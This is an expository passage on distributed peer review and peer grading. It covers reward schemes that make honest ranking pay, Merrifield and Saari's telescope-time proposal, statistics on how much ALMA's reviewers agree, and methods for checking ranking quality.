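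With two papers and no prior reason to favour either, graders who are right with probabilities q₁ and q₂ agree with probability

½ + ½(2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1).

This is above one half whenever both graders do better than guessing, and it is 62.5% when q₁ = q₂ = 0.75. So if the other grader is honest, a grader does best by reporting their real judgement. Chen and colleagues prove the same for longer rankings under a broad class of noise models that includes Mallows, even when graders differ in accuracy.

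They also prove the stronger result that an honest ranking has at least as good a chance of reaching any given payment as a false one. The proof starts from a false ranking and repeatedly swaps two neighbouring papers whose order contradicts the grader's own judgement. Each swap changes only one comparison and never lowers that chance. The result matters for students, who may care only about getting enough points for the next letter grade.

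Graders can get the maximum payment without reading anything if they all rank the papers by file number, because their rankings then agree. The organisers can prevent this by showing the papers to each grader under random labels. If graders then have no other way to coordinate, the only strategy that pays as well on average as honesty is for everyone to reverse their honest rankings.

When graders rank different subsets, the method compares each grader with one randomly chosen colleague and counts only the pairs both have ranked. Adding up agreement with all colleagues would still reward honesty on average, but the stronger guarantee could fail.

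In simulations with 25 Mallows voters ranking 30 items, the payments behaved as the theory predicted. Chen and colleagues also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which have no correct order. Submitting the observed ranking mostly paid more than submitting a random one, though not at every payment level, and the average payment fell as they scrambled a ranking more.

Agreement rewards work poorly with small bundles because two students rarely compare the same pair of papers. In the exam with 1,000 papers and k = 8, two randomly chosen students have an average of 0.0012 pairs in common, so the reward would be zero more than 99.8% of the time. It would always be zero in a design without repeated pairs, which is the best kind of assignment for accuracy.

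One solution is to give each bundle to two students and compare their rankings. Extending the earlier estimates suggests that this would reduce Borda's accuracy from 94.1% to 91.7% with error-free graders. The drop would be smaller, from about 87.8% to 86.8%, for graders as noisy as the Patras students of 2016, because a second opinion on the same bundle also helps to cancel mistakes. That loss seems acceptable for a reward that depends on 28 pairs.

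The theorem covers graders who care only about the reward. A student who would gain more by pushing down a rival may still do so, which is a reason to combine the reward with an impartial rule. Graders may also agree on something irrelevant, such as the author's institution. If most of them share a misconception, the reward favours those who repeat it.

### The proposal for telescope time

Michael Merrifield, an astronomer, once had three weeks to assess 113 applications for telescope time alongside a normal teaching schedule. In *Telescope time without tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) suggested that the applicants do this work themselves. Each applicant would rank m proposals from the same subfield, and anyone who failed to would have their own application disqualified. Borda points would then produce the overall ranking.

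Applicants would not report their own preferences, but the order that they expected the community to choose. Those whose lists came close to the final ranking would move up a few places. The measure of closeness is

Q = 1 − D/(m²/2) for even m,

where D adds up how many places each proposal's position in the applicant's list differs from its position among the same proposals in the final ranking. Q is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a complete reversal.

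In a simulation with 100 applicants, the referees could not distinguish proposals within ten places of each other but otherwise ranked correctly. With m = 8, the errors in the final ranking were about as large as this uncertainty. In another simulation, 10% of the referees ranked at random and 5% deliberately reversed their lists. Q mostly separated the three groups, so Merrifield and Saari suggested rewarding scores above 0.6 and penalising those below 0.3.

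A few hostile graders would do limited damage in a large exam, provided that they did not all target the same papers. If 15% of graders behaved like these referees and the other 85% made no mistakes, the correlation between true and reported positions would be 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. By the earlier formula, Borda's accuracy with k = 8 would fall from 94.1% to about 89.5%.

Merrifield and Saari worried that asking reviewers to predict the consensus would favour safe proposals over risky but exciting ones. Asking for predictions also works against the statistical reason for having many judges, because a reviewer who notices a flaw that others will probably miss has an incentive to ignore it.

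### How ALMA ranks its proposals

The largest system of this kind in astronomy belongs to ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. Its panels had grown to 158 reviewers by 2019, and a typical panel member assessed about 75 proposals that year. ALMA tried distributed review on 249 proposals and introduced it for most others in 2021. The Gemini Observatory started earlier, on a smaller scale. It uses the method for a fast-turnaround programme, which can take up at most 10% of telescope time, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020).

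ALMA received a record 1,843 proposals in the round that closed in April 2026 (ALMA, 2026). The 48 largest programmes go through a separate review. For every other proposal, one member of the team ranks ten proposals from 1 (strongest) to 10 and comments on each. Each reviewer ranks at most three such sets (Corvillón, 2026, *ALMA Proposal Review*). Reviewers first declare conflicts of interest and submit their rankings. They can then read each other's anonymous comments and revise their own reviews. If a reviewer misses the first deadline, ALMA rejects the proposal they represent.

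ALMA sorts proposals by the average of their ten ranks, which gives the same order as Borda points. Since 2023 it has also adjusted the ranks so that each broad field of astronomy gets a fair share of the top places. It does not use Merrifield and Saari's reward. Donovan Meyer and colleagues note that such a reward could penalise honest differences of opinion.

They also tested whether a Plackett-Luce model, which accounts for the strength of the other proposals in a set, would work better than averaging. In a simulation with 1,496 proposals and perfect reviewers, averaging placed proposals about 82 places from their true positions, while the model placed them about 27 places away. The model's advantage disappeared as the simulated reviewers became noisier. The real reviewers seem to be even noisier, so ALMA had good reason to keep averaging.

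### How much ALMA's reviewers agree

In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) compared five years of distributed review with eight years of panel review, covering more than 20,000 proposals. To make the two comparable, they converted panel members' scores into simulated rankings of ten proposals. The first column below shows what purely random rankings would give; its last figure follows from 1 − 2(0.9)¹⁰ + (0.8)¹⁰.

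| Measure | Random | Distributed review | Panels before discussion | Panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median standard deviation of a proposal's ranks | 2.9 | 2.63 | 2.59 | 2.40 |
| Pairs that two reviewers order the same way | 50% | 56–57% | 56–57% | 63–71% |
| Proposals ranked both first and last | 41% | 26% | similar | 17% |

ALMA's reviewers disagree a great deal, but so did the experts on its panels before they talked to each other. Discussion increased agreement but did not necessarily make the rankings more accurate, since panel members may have followed the most confident speaker rather than corrected real mistakes.

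If the proposals have a true order and reviewers make independent mistakes, the formula for agreement can be used to estimate the reviewers' accuracy. At 56.5% agreement, each reviewer would order about 68% of pairs correctly, assuming all reviewers and pairs are alike. If some pairs are easier than others, the average accuracy is lower.

The ranks also suggest how far the final list depends on who happened to review each proposal. Ranks from 1 to 10 have a variance of 8.25, and the typical variance among one proposal's ranks is 2.63², or 6.9. Only about 16% of the variation therefore comes from differences between proposals, which corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.16 between two reviewers. The average of N reviewers should then correlate with the average of N others by

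N·r / (1 + (N−1)·r),

or about 0.66 for N = 10. By a normal approximation, two separate sets of ten reviewers would agree on only about half of the top 15% of proposals.

This much noise would make Merrifield and Saari's reward unreliable. Random rankings of ten proposals have an average Q of 0.34, and by the same approximation honest ALMA reviewers would average about 0.45. More than one in ten honest reviewers would score below 0.3 and be penalised, while more than half of those who ranked at random would avoid the penalty. Q worked well in the original simulation because the competent referees made only small mistakes.

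### Does expertise matter?

ALMA tries to match proposals with reviewers who know the subject. It originally used keywords and now also uses machine learning to infer expertise from a reviewer's past proposals. In 2021, reviewers said they were experts or had some knowledge of the subject in 88% of their assignments.

Reviewers who knew little or nothing about a proposal's subject tended to rank it lower than average. Those with some knowledge tended to rank proposals slightly higher than average, while experts showed no such tendency. Under Borda-style merging, a proposal in an unusual field could therefore lose places simply because more non-experts reviewed it. The pattern does not show that experts rank proposals more accurately, since there is no true order to compare with.

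Carpenter and Corvillón found that career stage made little difference to the level of agreement, which ranged only from 55.7% to 56.9% across all combinations of students, younger researchers and senior ones. Excluding students would therefore barely reduce disagreement.

### Checking quality without a true ranking

*Planted items* come closest to a direct test. The organisers write a few papers whose order is clear and mix them into the bundles, as in the Patras experiments. If each of 1,000 students gets one planted pair and 80% order it correctly, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to assess the class but not any one student, since somebody who guesses is right half the time. Two planted papers in a bundle of eight also leave room for only six real ones, which lowers Borda's accuracy by about two percentage points when graders make no errors. And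 if the planted pair is easier to order than most real pairs, the test will overestimate the graders' accuracy.

*Split-half agreement* needs no additional reading. The organisers divide each paper's graders into two groups at random, merge each group's ballots separately and compare the two rankings. With ten reviewers as noisy as ALMA's, the correlation between the two halves would be about 0.49, which the formula above converts into 0.66 for full sets of ten. This check misses any mistake that both halves share. In the country rankings from the Patras exhibition, for example, two halves would probably have agreed closely even though a fifth of the merged pairs were wrong.

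In *repeated assignment*, a second, independent group assesses the same papers. Caragiannis describes how the organisers of the machine learning conference NIPS did this in 2014 with 166 submissions. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Such a test shows how much a real decision depends on luck, but it doubles the work for those papers and, like the split-half test, cannot detect a bias that both groups share. For example, two committees that both undervalue unusual research will agree to reject it.

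Organisers can also compare the result with an expert ranking. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports a trial in which applicants ranked proposals that the regular committee had also graded. The two results were somewhat correlated and agreed most clearly on the weakest proposals. The committee's favourite proposals were not in the trial, so it could not show whether applicants recognise the best ones. Low agreement would also have been hard to interpret, because either the applicants or the committee could have been wrong.

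Written comments can reveal errors that are not visible in the rankings. In ALMA's pilot, at least two reviewers mistakenly reversed the scale and gave rank 1 to the proposal they thought weakest. The staff redesigned the form and then tested 400 sets from the 2021 review by guessing, from the comments alone, which end of each ranking was the top. They found no reversed rankings, which suggests that at most 1.3% of all sets were reversed, though this kind of check detects only gross errors, not poor judgement.

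Comment quality is not a reliable measure of ranking quality. In 2025, ALMA reviewers rated 54% of a sample of their colleagues' comments as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality. Comments by reviewers who knew little about the subject got similar ratings to those by experts, even though the 2021 data had shown that the two groups rank proposals differently.
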